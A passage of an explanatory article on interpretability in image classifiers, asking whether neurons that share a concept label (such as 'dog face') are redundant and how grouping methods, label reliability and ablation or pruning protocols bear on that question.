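# Are Neurons That Detect the Same Concept Redundant? Testing Concept Groups in Vision Networks by Pruning

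## What does it mean for neurons that share a concept to be redundant?

A neural network that classifies images contains thousands of small computing units called neurons. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how such networks work inside, try to identify what each neuron responds to. They often find several neurons in one network that respond to the same thing, such as dog faces, stripes or wheels. A concept group is a set of neurons that people or a labelling program judge to respond to one recognisable concept. Its members may carry the same information, in which case some could be removed without loss, or each may contribute something of its own. One way to find out is to remove members and measure the change in the network's accuracy. What that test measures depends on the meaning of "redundant", which has at least two meanings, and a group can be redundant in one sense but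 not in another.

InceptionV1 is an image classifier trained on ImageNet, where about a hundred of the 1,000 classes are dog breeds. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examined its neurons individually and found many that respond to dogs and their heads. Over three layers, the network has two mirrored pathways, one for dog heads facing left and one for heads facing right, each inhibiting the other. Neurons that respond to both directions appear only after these layers. The label "dog head" fits neurons from either pathway, but the two pathways are not copies of each other. In the conference slides *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah reported that removing the detector for right-facing heads and necks made the network misclassify animals facing right. The slide gives no figures, so the size of the loss is unknown, but the left-facing neurons evidently did not make up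 for it.

Other groups look less clear-cut. In *NeuroCartography*, Park, Das and colleagues (2021) built a tool that clusters neurons by concept and maps them so that related concepts lie close together. In their example, one neuron in the "dog face" cluster lies far from the others. The label doesn't show whether this neuron is a copy that happens to lie apart or detects something else about dogs.

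### Neurons, activations and predictions

A neuron takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight that training has fixed, and adds them up together with a constant. In many networks the sum then passes through a function called ReLU, which keeps positive values and turns negative ones into zero:

y = max(0, b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)

The result y is the neuron's activation. In a convolutional network such as InceptionV1, a neuron applies the same small grid of weights at every position in the image, so its output is a map of activations, high where its pattern occurs and low elsewhere. Engineers call the neuron a channel and its output a feature map. Each channel counts as one neuron, and removing it removes the entire map.

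A vision transformer instead cuts the image into square patches and keeps a list of numbers for each. Attention layers move information between patches, and they alternate with small fully connected networks that process each patch separately. A neuron is one hidden unit in one of these small networks. It has one activation per patch, so its activations over a whole image also form a coarse map.

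Both designs end in a readout, a classifier that computes one score per class from the last layer's activations. The class with the highest score is the prediction. A dog-face neuron in the middle of the network therefore affects whether the prediction is "Maltese dog" only through the weights that later neurons apply to its activation. Those weights may be large or tiny, and their signs may differ between later neurons.

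Ablating a neuron means replacing its activation with a fixed or unrelated value (often zero) while leaving all weights unchanged. Pruning a neuron means removing it from the network, after which the engineer may or may not retrain the rest. Without retraining, deleting a channel has the same effect as fixing the output it passes on at zero. Ablation and pruning differ more in purpose than in operation. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) describes ablation as a way to see how important a neuron is, and pruning as a way to compress a network while trying to lose little performance.

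### Redundant for the network, redundant as information

Let T be the set of neurons that an experimenter removes, and A(T) the share of test images that the network classifies correctly without them, its other weights unchanged. A(∅) is the accuracy with nothing removed. T is functionally redundant if

A(∅) − A(T) ≤ ε

for some tolerance ε that the experimenter chooses, say half a percentage point. The condition is one-sided because removal sometimes helps. In a small digit classifier, *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports two neurons whose removal improved accuracy on one class, the digit five.

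Whether neurons count as redundant depends on the test images. If a network tested on 1,000 equally common classes stops recognising one breed of dog, its overall accuracy falls by at most a tenth of a percentage point, well within that tolerance, even though its accuracy on that breed falls to zero.

Informational redundancy is about what the activations contain, whether or not the network uses it. Let C be the thing to be known, for instance whether the image shows a dog face, and let R be the neurons of the same layer that remain. Writing a set's letter for the activations of its neurons, T is informationally redundant if

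I(C; T | R) = 0

The quantity on the left is conditional mutual information. It is the average amount, usually in bits, by which knowing the activations in T reduces the uncertainty about C that remains once every activation in R is known. If it is zero, no method can predict C better from R and T together than the best method can from R alone.

R has to come from the same layer. The previous layer's activations fully determine a layer's activations, so if R included the previous layer, every neuron in the network would count as redundant. Redundancy also depends on the choice of C. Suppose a layer has one neuron for left-facing dog heads and another for dog heads in any pose. The left-facing neuron may add nothing to detecting whether a dog is present, but it may be indispensable for telling which way the dog faces.

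Neither kind of redundancy implies the other. Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019), in *Frivolous Units*, show this by construction for two closely related notions. They call neurons prunable if the network's output hardly changes when they are removed, and redundant if their activations are a linear combination of those of other neurons in the layer. (An exact linear combination cannot add information about any C, so redundancy in their sense is a special case of informational redundancy.) They start from a narrow network whose last hidden layer has activations u and readout weights θ, and then double that layer in ways that leave the output exactly as it was:

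| Activations of the doubled layer | Readout weights | Effect of deleting the second half | Can the second half add information? |
|---|---|---|---|
| u, u | θ, 0 | none | no |
| u, v (v orthogonal to u) | θ, 0 | none | yes |
| u, u | ½(θ + b), ½(θ − b) | large if b is large | no |

The last row is surprising because deleting either copy makes the output wrong, even though the copies are identical. For example, if a single neuron has θ = 1 and b = 9, its two copies get readout weights of 5 and −4, which still sum to 1. Deleting the second copy makes the output five times too large, and deleting the first gives it the wrong sign. In the middle row, deleting v does not affect the output, even if v holds information found nowhere else in the layer, because the readout does not use v.

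Accuracy under fixed weights measures functional redundancy. Showing that neurons carry redundant information takes further evidence, such as a new readout fitted to the surviving activations. This distinction also has some bearing on trained networks. Casper and colleagues trained versions of AlexNet, an older convolutional network, that differed only in width and in their random starting weights. Wider networks were much more resistant to random ablation under one method of setting the starting weights, but the gain was considerably smaller under the other. The growth in correlation between neurons also depended on how the starting weights were set.

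### Stand-ins inside the group and outside it

Let G be a concept group, S some of its members, and O all the neurons of the layer that do not belong to G. The surviving members, G∖S, can stand in for those removed if

I(C; S | G∖S) = 0

This is redundancy within the group. Neurons that are not members can stand in for the whole group if

I(C; G | O) = 0

This is backup outside the group. The formulas differ in which neurons are removed and which ones the observer can still see, and either can hold without the other. Suppose a layer has two exact copies of a dog-face neuron and no other information about dogs. Each copy can replace the other, but the rest of the layer cannot replace both. If a layer instead has a left-facing and a right-facing neuron under the common label "dog head", along with neurons for snouts, ears and fur that together identify every dog, the two "dog head" neurons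 cannot replace each other, but the layer can still identify every dog without them.

An experiment that removes some members of a group and leaves the rest of the layer alone tests a third condition, I(C; S | O ∪ (G∖S)) = 0, which means that the removed neurons S add no information about the concept C beyond what the surviving members and the neurons outside the group already provide. If the outside neurons alone carry all the information the group has about C, this condition holds for every choice of S. So even if removing some members has no effect, the group's members may still have nothing in common beyond their label.

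Redundancy within the group guarantees the third condition when the removed neurons are exact functions of the survivors. Otherwise the condition can fail, even though the observer sees more. Suppose two on/off neurons are each on half the time, independently, and C is true when exactly one of them is on. Given either neuron alone, C is equally likely to be true or false, but the two together determine it. If only one of them belongs to the group, it may add nothing to what the other members reveal about C and still be essential to the layer.

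Neurons that are each redundant individually may not be redundant as a group. If three neurons are copies of one another, the network can do without any one of them because the other two remain, but it may not be able to do without all three.

### Stricter and looser definitions

The same two words, functional and informational, appear with somewhat different meanings in Hartman, Jayaraman and colleagues (2026), in *Skip-It?*. Their subject is vision-language models, which answer text questions about images, and they ask which layers such a model can skip. They compare two representations, X and Y, typically the activations of one layer and of the layer before it, and define four kinds of redundancy:

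- Geometric redundancy: the average distance between X and Y is below ε. The distance is usually cosine distance, which depends on the angle between the two lists of activations.
- Proximal redundancy: the distance is below a threshold t with probability at least 1 − ε.
- Functional redundancy: E‖E[Z | X] − E[Z | Y]‖² < ε, where Z is the quantity the task asks for. The best possible prediction of Z from X is, on average, close to the best possible prediction from Y.
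- Informational redundancy: H(X | Y) < ε, where H is conditional entropy. Whoever knows Y can work out X almost completely.

Distances take little computation to measure, and much of the paper is about what they imply. Proximal redundancy implies geometric redundancy when large distances are improbable enough. Geometric redundancy implies functional redundancy if small changes in the activations don't abruptly change the best prediction. Informational redundancy implies functional redundancy when Z is bounded, activations take discrete values (as they do in a computer's finite memory), and the earlier layer holds no information about Z that the later one lacks.

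*Skip-It?* defines functional redundancy in terms of ideal predictors, whereas A(T) measures one particular network with its weights as they are. In the example with weights 5 and −4, an ideal predictor would do equally well with one copy or two, so the copies would count as redundant under this definition even though removing one could make accuracy collapse. The paper's informational redundancy requires more than I(C; T | R) = 0, because the surviving neurons must reveal everything about the removed activations, including variation unrelated to dogs. An appendix discusses a version tied to a target variable, and splits conditional mutual information into a unique part, which only the added component has, and a synergistic part, which appears only when components are combined, as with the on/off neurons above. *Skip-It?* also acknowledges that its informational notion means little between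 successive layers, for the same reason that R was kept within one layer. It describes the notion as more useful for comparing tokens, the units of input that a model processes side by side, and neurons of one layer are in a similar position.

Their results give some reason to be careful about using distance to judge function, because a small difference between two representations can matter a great deal. When image information entered LLaVA 1.5 13B at layer 4 instead of at the start, accuracy on general questions about images went from 78.2% to 77.9%. The average distance between adjacent layers there was 0.025. In Qwen 2.5 VL the corresponding distance was only a little larger, 0.032, but accuracy fell from 82.3% to 58.7%. Distance may not be the whole explanation, since skipping layers also changes how image and text interact. These results also concern layers of models built around a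 language model, not neurons in a vision network.

Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check a system's behaviour, is a far stricter test. In *Pruning and Slicing Neural Networks using Formal Verification*, Lahav and Katz (2021) replace a neuron's activation function with a simple linear one, such as a constant zero. They call the neuron result-preserving redundant if the network still assigns the same label to every possible input, even if the scores change. In their example, an input's scores for two labels change from 1.3 and 0.3 to 1.0 and 0.6, so the first label still has the higher score. They also define stricter conditions. A neuron is phase-redundant if its ReLU never switches between its two linear pieces on any input, and forward-redundant if the effect of replacing it cancels out completely some layers later. A looser condition, relaxed redundancy, allows an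 error at the neuron itself, up to a set bound.

If a set of neurons T passes the result-preserving test, removing it leaves accuracy unchanged on any test set, so A(T) = A(∅). Unchanged accuracy doesn't prove that T passes, because the network could misclassify twenty dogs it used to get right and correctly classify twenty cats it used to get wrong. For this reason, Casper and colleagues counted unchanged labels instead of correct ones. But even a proof that no label ever changes would not establish whether the removed neurons were informationally redundant, because they may have held information that the network never used.

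Two findings from Lahav and Katz carry over to concept groups. They studied 45 small networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft, each with 310 neurons. About 4% of the neurons were phase-redundant over the full range of inputs, but when they split the range into 32,768 pieces, the average within a piece was 67.3%. More neurons are redundant when the range of inputs is narrower, so a neuron that is inactive on pictures of dogs may be active on other pictures. Neurons that passed the result-preserving test individually still had to be checked together, and the sets they selected passed this joint check in 75% of the pieces where they tried it. Such proofs are much harder for image networks, which have far more inputs than the five these networks have.

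### What depends on the answer

Redundancy matters first because it affects how much a concept label explains. Labelling methods aim for short labels; *LINE* (2026), for instance, uses a language model to describe a vision neuron in one to three words, based on the concepts that activate it most. One label can describe a whole group if its neurons are copies of each other, but otherwise it hides their differences. For example, *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* mentions a neuron that correlates best with the concept "cat" but appears to detect whiskers pointing left. Even neurons that are redundant for their shared concept may also respond to other things. Olah and colleagues describe a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to several unrelated things, in this case cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They also found that InceptionV1 spreads its information about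 cars over neurons that mostly detect dogs, so removing a group of those "dog" neurons might well impair its recognition of cars.

Redundancy also affects how to interpret an ablation. In the digit classifier of *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, two neurons in the first hidden layer both represented the digit six. The network misclassified a major part of the sixes when both were removed, but not when only one was. An experimenter who tested neurons one at a time would have concluded that neither had much to do with sixes. Testing every combination is rarely possible, since even a group of ten neurons has 1,023 non-empty subsets, which is one reason to use concept groups to choose which neurons to remove together.

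An engineer compressing a network can simply delete functionally redundant neurons. But if two neurons are exact copies with unbalanced weights, such as 5 and −4, the engineer has to delete one and give the remaining one their combined weight of 1. Which kind of redundancy is more common seems to depend on the network. When Casper and colleagues trained wider versions of ResNet18 and Inception-v3 on ImageNet, the number of prunable neurons grew much faster than the size of the network, while the number of linearly redundant neurons grew roughly in proportion to it.

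## How are neurons grouped by concept, and what does the grouping guarantee?

Whether the members of a concept group can replace one another depends partly on the rule that someone used to form the group. Four rules are common:

- Shared top images: two neurons belong together if the same images, or patches of images, activate them most strongly.
- Shared labels: a program finds the word or phrase that best fits each neuron's activations, and neurons with the same label form a group. The program may compare activations with images in which people have outlined every object (segmentation labels), or it may match images with text.
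- Similar embeddings: a vision-language model, which turns pictures and descriptions into lists of numbers so that a picture and its description get similar lists, converts each neuron's top patches into such a list (an embedding). Neurons with similar lists belong together.
- Correlated activations: two neurons belong together if their activations rise and fall together over many images.

### NeuroCartography: shared images, then shared positions

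NeuroCartography, the system in which Park and colleagues found the outlying "dog face" neuron, was an early attempt to group the neurons of a large vision network automatically. It works on one layer of InceptionV1 at a time and starts from top images. For each neuron, it finds the 200 images, out of ImageNet's 1.2 million, in which the neuron's activation map reaches its highest values. If X and Y are the top images of two neurons, their similarity is

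s = |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|

This ratio, the Jaccard similarity, is 0 if the neurons share no top image and 1 if they share all of them. Comparing every pair of neurons would take too long, so the system uses hashing. It computes a series of short codes from each neuron's set of images, in such a way that similar sets often get the same codes. With the settings that Park and colleagues chose, two neurons land in the same preliminary group with probability

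1 − (1 − s³)²⁰⁰⁰

This rule is lenient. Two neurons that share only 36 of their top 200 images have a similarity of about 0.1, but under the formula, they have an 86% chance of landing in the same preliminary group.

Preliminary groups can therefore mix concepts that tend to occur in the same photographs, such as cars and roads. To separate them, NeuroCartography compares where in the image the neurons are active. It samples up to 100 of the group's top images and marks every position where a neuron's activation is above zero, no longer considering how strong the activation is. The overlap between two neurons is the number of positions where both are active divided by the number where at least one is. The system again uses hashing instead of a full comparison, but with much stricter settings. On a single image, two neurons have about a 9% chance of matching if their overlap is 0.7 and a 99%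 chance if it is 0.9. But the system groups two neurons if they match on at least one sampled image, so neurons that overlap closely on one image can be grouped even if they behave differently on the others.

Comparing positions catches some differences between neurons. In InceptionV1, neurons that detect curves of different orientations share many top images and land in the same preliminary group, but NeuroCartography then separates them because they are active in different places. Other differences are left within groups by design. Park and colleagues want neurons that detect the faces of different dog breeds to be in one group, although these neurons aren't interchangeable in a network that has to name the breed. They also chose some of the hashing settings for the semantic coherence of the example patches in the resulting groups.

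Park and colleagues tested whether the groups made sense to people by recruiting 244 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each task showed example patches for a set of six neurons. In most tasks, five neurons came from one group and the sixth, the intruder, came from elsewhere in the network. In the others, all six were random. The workers selected the neurons that belonged together, if any, and described them with a short label. They gave 3,374 judgements on 99 sets.

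| Groups | Intruder wrongly included | Area under the ROC curve | Similarity of workers' labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked | 6.1% | 0.97 | 0.59 |
| NeuroCartography | 11.8% | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Baseline | 30.6% (random neurons) | 0.50 (guessing) | 0.30 (labels of different groups) |

The area under the ROC curve is the probability that a randomly chosen member of a group was selected by a larger share of workers than a randomly chosen intruder. Label similarity came from a language model, so "dots" and "round objects" count as close.

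By these measures, the groups are almost as coherent as hand-picked ones. But the intruders were random neurons, so workers mostly had to tell dog faces from something unrelated to dogs. They could do this without noticing that one neuron prefers terriers and another spaniels, or that one responds to heads facing left. The experiment supports the claim that neurons in a group look alike to people, but it didn't test whether the network needs all of them. Park and colleagues suggested that a later evaluation could examine how far the groups capture redundant semantics, for example by tracking accuracy while pruning neurons.

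### SemanticLens: a number for similarity

Four years later, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, proposed a score for redundancy. Their method, SemanticLens, gives every neuron a position in the embedding space of a second, pretrained network:

1. Find the test images that activate the neuron most strongly. About 30 are enough on ImageNet, because more images hardly change the result.
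2. Crop each image to the part that matters to the neuron. A technique called Concept Relevance Propagation estimates how much each part of the image contributed to the activation, and the crop leaves out parts that contributed less than 1% of the maximum. (For vision transformers, where this technique was not available, the crops rely on the neuron's enlarged activation map.)
3. Feed each crop to the pretrained network, which turns it into a vector.
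4. Average the vectors. The result, ϑ, is the neuron's semantic vector.

The pretrained network can be a vision-language model such as CLIP, which also lets researchers search for neurons by text. For the redundancy scores, Dreyer and colleagues used DINOv2, an image-only model, by default.

The similarity of neurons k and j is the cosine of the angle between their semantic vectors:

s(k, j) = (ϑₖ · ϑⱼ) / (‖ϑₖ‖ ‖ϑⱼ‖)

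It is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. To get the redundancy score of a set of m neurons, take each neuron's highest similarity to any other neuron in the set, and average these values:

redundancy = (1/m) Σₖ maxⱼ≠ₖ s(k, j)

Suppose, for example, that semantic vectors had only two components instead of hundreds:

| Neuron | Semantic vector | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | Similarity to C | Highest |
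|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (dog face) | (1, 0) | – | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| B (dog snout) | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | – | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| C (fur) | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.6 | – | 0.6 |

The redundancy score is (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.6) / 3 ≈ 0.73.

The score depends only on each neuron's closest match, so it doesn't show how many neurons a network could spare. If four neurons all have a similarity of 0.9 to one another, their score is 0.9. Two dog neurons and two wheel neurons, with a similarity of 0.9 within each pair and almost none between the pairs, also score 0.9. Even if a similarity of 0.9 meant that one neuron could fully replace another, the network could spare three neurons from the first set but only two from the second.

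Dreyer and colleagues warn that neurons with high semantic similarity need not be functionally redundant. In their example, the stripes of a zebra and a striped boarfish are semantically similar but form different patterns in the image, and a network that has to tell the two animals apart may use them very differently.

The tests of the similarity measure compared it with human perception. Participants saw three sets of ten crops, two from one neuron and one from another, and had to find the odd one out. After careless responses were removed, they were right in 85.6% of cases, while the semantic vectors identified the correct set over 97% of the time. The measure also correlated well with how similar people judged the sets to be. But the two neurons were a random pair from the same layer, so most comparisons were presumably between quite different concepts.

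There is some indirect evidence that the redundancy score is related to function. Dreyer and colleagues trained a convolutional network called VGG-13 with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training (40% of them in this case). Dropout encourages the network to develop neurons that can substitute for one another, and the score rose in VGG-13, though it changed little in ResNets trained the same way. Among networks trained on all of ImageNet, larger and wider ones such as ResNet101 had higher scores, as expected if extra neurons duplicate existing ones. A direct test would remove neurons with high similarity scores and compare the loss of accuracy with that from removing other neurons.

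The study included one pruning experiment, with a different aim. The network classified photographs of skin lesions as melanoma or something else, and it relied partly on irrelevant features such as rulers, plasters and reddish skin. Dreyer and colleagues used labels to find the neurons that responded to these features, which made up 40 of the 512 in the penultimate layer, and pruned them without retraining. Accuracy on clean images rose slightly. But when they tinted images red, the pruned network's accuracy on non-melanoma lesions still fell by over 20%. Either the labels had missed some of the neurons that respond to redness, or neurons with other labels carried the same information. In both cases, a group that looked complete did not contain everything the layer had learned about its concept.

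### What the strongest activations leave out

NeuroCartography characterises a neuron by one in every 6,000 images, and SemanticLens by about 30 of ImageNet's 50,000 test images. Two neurons can respond most strongly to the same images but respond differently to most others. Later layers receive a neuron's activation on every image, and moderate activations may matter most when an image is hard to classify.

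Cropping also removes information about where the pattern was in the image, and resizing the crop for the pretrained network removes information about how large it was. A neuron for close-ups of dog faces and a neuron for small, distant ones could therefore have nearly the same semantic vector. NeuroCartography retains information about position, at least on the images it samples.

Breed may be the most important difference between dog neurons in a network trained on ImageNet. Dreyer and colleagues labelled the penultimate layer of a ResNet50v2 and found over a hundred neurons related to dogs. Many of these may serve to tell ImageNet's dog breeds apart, so they are not necessarily superfluous. For example, this network had a neuron specifically for the Komondor, a dog with a coat like a mop, whereas an otherwise similar network with less training used one "mop-like" neuron for both Komondors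 and actual mops. The label "dog" would cover the Komondor neuron along with all the others, even if no other neuron could replace it.

Some neurons also respond to the absence of a concept. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) says that a neuron encodes a concept's absence if adding the concept to an image lowers the neuron's activation. A network can build such a neuron by combining a negative weight from an earlier neuron that detects the concept with some other input that activates the neuron when the concept isn't there. The paper's main example is the Irish setter. A network can recognise one by the setter's own features, but it can also use the absence of a similar breed's snout, such as the Sussex spaniel's.

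To see what this does to a concept group, suppose that neuron A detects a reddish-brown coat and that neuron B does the same but subtracts the evidence for a spaniel's snout:

A = max(0, coat), B = max(0, coat − snout)

For a photograph of a setter with coat = 1 and snout = 0, neurons A and B both have an activation of 1. For a spaniel with a slightly less typical coat, with coat = 0.8 and snout = 1, A is 0.8 and B is 0. The images that activate each neuron most strongly show setters, so any rule based on top images would group the two neurons together. But only B separates the breeds clearly, and removing it may make the network worse at telling them apart.

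Hesse and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a small network built by hand to distinguish movement to the right from movement in both directions. One output adds evidence for rightward movement and subtracts evidence for leftward movement. The inputs with the highest activation showed the rightward part but not that leftward movement suppresses the output. The researchers found this suppression by searching for inputs that minimise the activation. In a network with ReLU, this search has to use the value before ReLU is applied, because suppression and inactivity both appear as zero afterwards. Hesse and colleagues report that encoded absences are common and that networks trained on ImageNet use them, especially to tell similar classes apart.

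### How reliable are the labels?

Another weakness of groups based on labels is that a neuron's label may be wrong or may depend on the images used to find it. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) describe labelling as a search through a list of candidate concepts. A labelling method records the activations of a neuron f on a set of images, called the probing dataset, and chooses the concept c with the highest similarity to f on that dataset. Methods differ mainly in how they measure similarity. Yan and colleagues asked how far the measured similarity can be from the true similarity, which is the value that an unlimited supply of images would give.

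The answer depends heavily on how rare the concept is. One common measure, AUROC, is the probability that a random image with the concept activates the neuron more than a random image without it. With n images, of which a share ρ shows the concept, the error stays below

√( ln(2/δ) / (2ρ(1 − ρ)n) )

with probability at least 1 − δ. For 10,000 images and 95% confidence, this is 0.03 if half the images show the concept. If one in a thousand does, it is 0.43, which is almost useless for a measure where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect match gives 1. A single ImageNet class makes up about one image in a thousand, so labels for individual breeds are in this range unless the probing dataset has extra dogs. In simulations with such a rare concept, other measures, including the overlap between the images that activate the neuron and those that show the concept, had considerably smaller errors than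 AUROC.

Yan and colleagues also measured how stable labels are. They drew 100 new datasets from the original one by sampling images with replacement, labelled the neurons of a ResNet-50 afresh on each, and counted how often each label came up. They did this with Network Dissection, which finds the type of outlined object that best matches a neuron's activation map, and with CLIP-Dissect, which uses CLIP to match neurons with words. Network Dissection gave more stable and more concrete labels, possibly because it uses the location of the activation. The labels from CLIP-Dissect varied more and included abstract words such as "fostering" and "bibliographic". A neuron that changes its label also changes its group. One remedy is to keep a set of plausible labels for each neuron. Yan and colleagues add labels to the set, most frequent first, until it accounts for at least 95 of the 100 runs,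 and they prove a lower bound on the probability that the set contains the right one. The proof assumes that the right label was among the candidates and that it fits the neuron better than any other by a clear margin.

A stable label can still be wrong, so *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) checks labels with new images. Its method, SIEVE, first looks for neurons that respond selectively by comparing the 99th percentile of each neuron's activations with the median. It then clusters the image patches that activate each neuron most strongly, uses CLIP to find candidate labels for each cluster, and has an image generator draw pictures of each candidate concept. If a label is right, its pictures should activate the neuron strongly, and the activation rate measures how often they do. For one ResNet-18 neuron, the candidate labels included "small round beards", with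 an activation rate of 0.26, and "curly dense coat", with a rate of 0.98.

For the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50, Ji and colleagues report average activation rates of 45% for Network Dissection, 55% to 58% for CLIP-Dissect (depending on the list of candidate concepts) and about 86% for SIEVE. Some of SIEVE's advantage probably comes from selection, since it discards neurons without a clear preference and labels that fail the check. Even so, the low rates of the earlier methods suggest that many neurons in a group based on unverified labels don't respond reliably to the group's concept. If removing such a neuron has no effect, the reason may be that it never belonged in the group.

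SIEVE also produces more specific labels. In a vision transformer, it described one neuron with phrases such as "short dense coat", where other methods may give only "dog". More specific labels lead to smaller groups whose members have more in common. However, a high activation rate shows only that the concept activates the neuron, which may also respond to other things.

### Which rules make redundancy likely?

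A shared label would guarantee redundancy if it described both neurons perfectly, because each neuron would then be active exactly when the concept is present. Actual labels fit far less well. Yan and colleagues simulate an ordinary concept that appears in 5% of images and a neuron that is active on 5% of images, where the two coincide on 3% of all images. If two neurons both match the concept this well, each is active on 3% of all images within the concept's 5%, so they must overlap on at least 1%. They need not overlap on images without the concept. Two neurons that fit the same label equally well could therefore be active together on just 1% of images, even though each is active on 5%.

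Correlation comes much closer to a guarantee because it compares neurons with each other rather than with a concept. If the correlation between two neurons is exactly 1 or −1, each activation is a linear function of the other, so either neuron is informationally redundant while the other remains. Removing one may still lower accuracy if the weights are unbalanced, as in the example with 5 and −4. If the correlation is 0.9, a linear function of one neuron reproduces 0.9² = 81% of the variance of the other, and the remaining 19% may be important.

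A high correlation between two neurons can come entirely from the difference between images that show the concept and images that don't. Suppose that a tenth of the test images show dogs and that two neurons are silent on all the others. On the dog images, both have an average activation of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.3, but they vary independently, perhaps because they respond most strongly to different breeds. Over all images, their covariance is 0.1 − 0.1² = 0.09 and the variance of each is 0.1 × (1 + 0.3²) − 0.1² = 0.099, so the correlation is 0.91. On the dog images alone, it is zero. Either neuron is enough to detect a dog, but each may carry information about the breed that the other lacks.

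Neurons for different concepts can also be highly correlated if the concepts tend to appear together. For example, NeuroCartography's map puts "dog face" close to "furry body" because neurons for the two concepts often respond most strongly to the same images. The two neurons may be nearly interchangeable for detecting dogs when a photograph shows both the face and the body, but not when it shows only the head.

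Similar embeddings and shared top images are about as weak as labels as evidence of redundancy, since both depend on the few images that activate a neuron most. NeuroCartography's comparison of activation maps is somewhat stronger evidence, but it ignores the strength of the activations and can be based on a single photograph. To judge before pruning whether the neurons in a "dog face" group are likely to be redundant, a researcher could use linear regression to predict each neuron's activations from those of the others, using only images of dogs. The share of variance that the regression explains indicates redundancy more directly than any of the labels. If it is close to 1, the other neurons can reproduce nearly everything the neuron contributes on those images. A low share would not prove that the neuron is indispensable, because the regression misses nonlinear relationships and the unexplained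 part may have nothing to do with dogs.

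## How is the pruning test carried out?

A regression on activations can suggest that the neurons in a "dog face" group duplicate one another. Testing whether the network needs all of them requires removing some and measuring how well it still classifies images. The result depends on what replaces the removed activations, the order of removal, the performance measure, and which other removals are used for comparison.

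### A protocol

Take a network trained on ImageNet, and suppose that ten of the 512 neurons in one of its layers form a "dog face" group. A test could go as follows:

1. Divide the images into three sets. Form the group on the first, compute replacement values on the second, and measure performance only on the third.
2. Write down the hypothesis before removing anything, and put a number in it. An example is "If any one member remains, accuracy on dog breeds falls by less than one percentage point." List the dog classes, and settle on a replacement value and a measure.
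3. Draw random groups of ten from the same layer, matched to the concept group in activation size and downstream weight.
4. Run the intact network on the third set and save its scores for every image.
5. Remove members step by step without changing any weights, and run the network on the same images after each step. Do the same with every random group.
6. Repeat everything, including the grouping, in networks that started training from different random weights.

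ImageNet's training images can supply the first two sets and its 50,000 validation images the third. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Hod, Filan and colleagues removed clusters of neurons from image classifiers and measured accuracy on test images that they had not used to form the clusters. If a group is formed and tested on the same images, chance can make it look more important than it is, because some neurons that matter for one set of 50 terrier pictures don't matter for other terrier pictures.

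The hypothesis has to be stated before the experiment because, with ten neurons, several orders of removal and 1,000 classes, some combination will support almost any conclusion.

### Which value replaces the activation?

Suppose that a neuron has an activation of 10 on the one image in ten that shows a dog, and 0 on all others. There are four common replacements:

- Zero. This assumes that zero means "nothing detected", which is reasonable for a ReLU neuron that is usually inactive, but not for one that is always strongly active. The result applies directly to a network from which an engineer has deleted the neuron.
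- The neuron's mean, here 1. Later neurons then receive the same input as before on average, although the neuron itself may never take this value.
- Its value on another image, chosen at random (resampling). Here this is 10 with a probability of one in ten and 0 otherwise. Each value is normal for the neuron, but it can contradict the rest of the layer, for instance by adding a dog signal to a photograph of a car.
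- A fitted constant, chosen to do as little harm as possible (optimal ablation).

In a convolutional layer, a constant fills the neuron's whole feature map, whereas resampling copies the whole map from the other image.

A replacement can lower performance in two ways, which *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information that later neurons would have used. Spoofing inserts false information, which makes the network treat the image as a different one or puts the network in a state that never occurred in training. Only the damage from deletion bears on redundancy. In the paper's example, a classifier relies on a single component to tell its two possible inputs apart. Without the component's information, the classifier should give each label a probability of one half, for a loss of log 2 ≈ 0.69. If the component has the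 value that belongs to the other input, the classifier gives the correct label a probability of zero, and the loss is infinite.

Optimal ablation keeps spoofing to a minimum. Let M(x) be the intact network's output for image x, let M(x, a) be the output when the removed neurons have the constant values a, and let L measure the difference between the two outputs. The optimal constants are

a* = arg minₐ E[L(M(X, a), M(X))]

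Li and Janson find the optimal constants by starting from the mean and adjusting by gradient descent. They prove that no replacement chosen independently of the image has a lower expected loss. The expected loss under resampling, for example, is an average of the losses from many constants, and an average can't be lower than its smallest term. Any loss above this minimum must therefore come from spoofing.

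Zeroing is therefore better evidence that a network can do without a group than that it needs the group. If zeroing a group hardly changes the network's output, the optimal constants would change it even less, so the network can do without the group's information. If zeroing does a lot of damage, the cause may be the zeros themselves rather than the lost information. Li and Janson measured this effect in the language model GPT-2-small, on sentences that it had to complete with the right name. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zeroing, 17.7% of that under resampling and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. Their components were attention heads and entire fully connected blocks, so the ratios may be quite different for single neurons in a vision network.

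Optimal ablation has its own drawbacks. The experimenter must fit the constants for all removed neurons jointly and refit them for each set of neurons. Li and Janson also acknowledge that some spoofing may remain if every possible value conveys something about the image, and that the fitted constants may activate mechanisms that the network did not use before.

Replacing a neuron's output with its mean can do more damage than replacing it with zero. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found this in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and they used zero in all their main experiments. One possible reason is that ReLU neurons are often inactive. In the example above, the neuron outputs zero on nine images out of ten and never outputs its mean.

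Means and resampled values also depend on the images they come from. Resampling from random ImageNet photographs removes the information that a dog is present, while resampling from dog photographs keeps that information and removes only the differences between dogs, such as breed and pose. Dog photographs are therefore the better choice for testing whether a group's members carry different information about breeds.

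### When zeroing and resampling disagree

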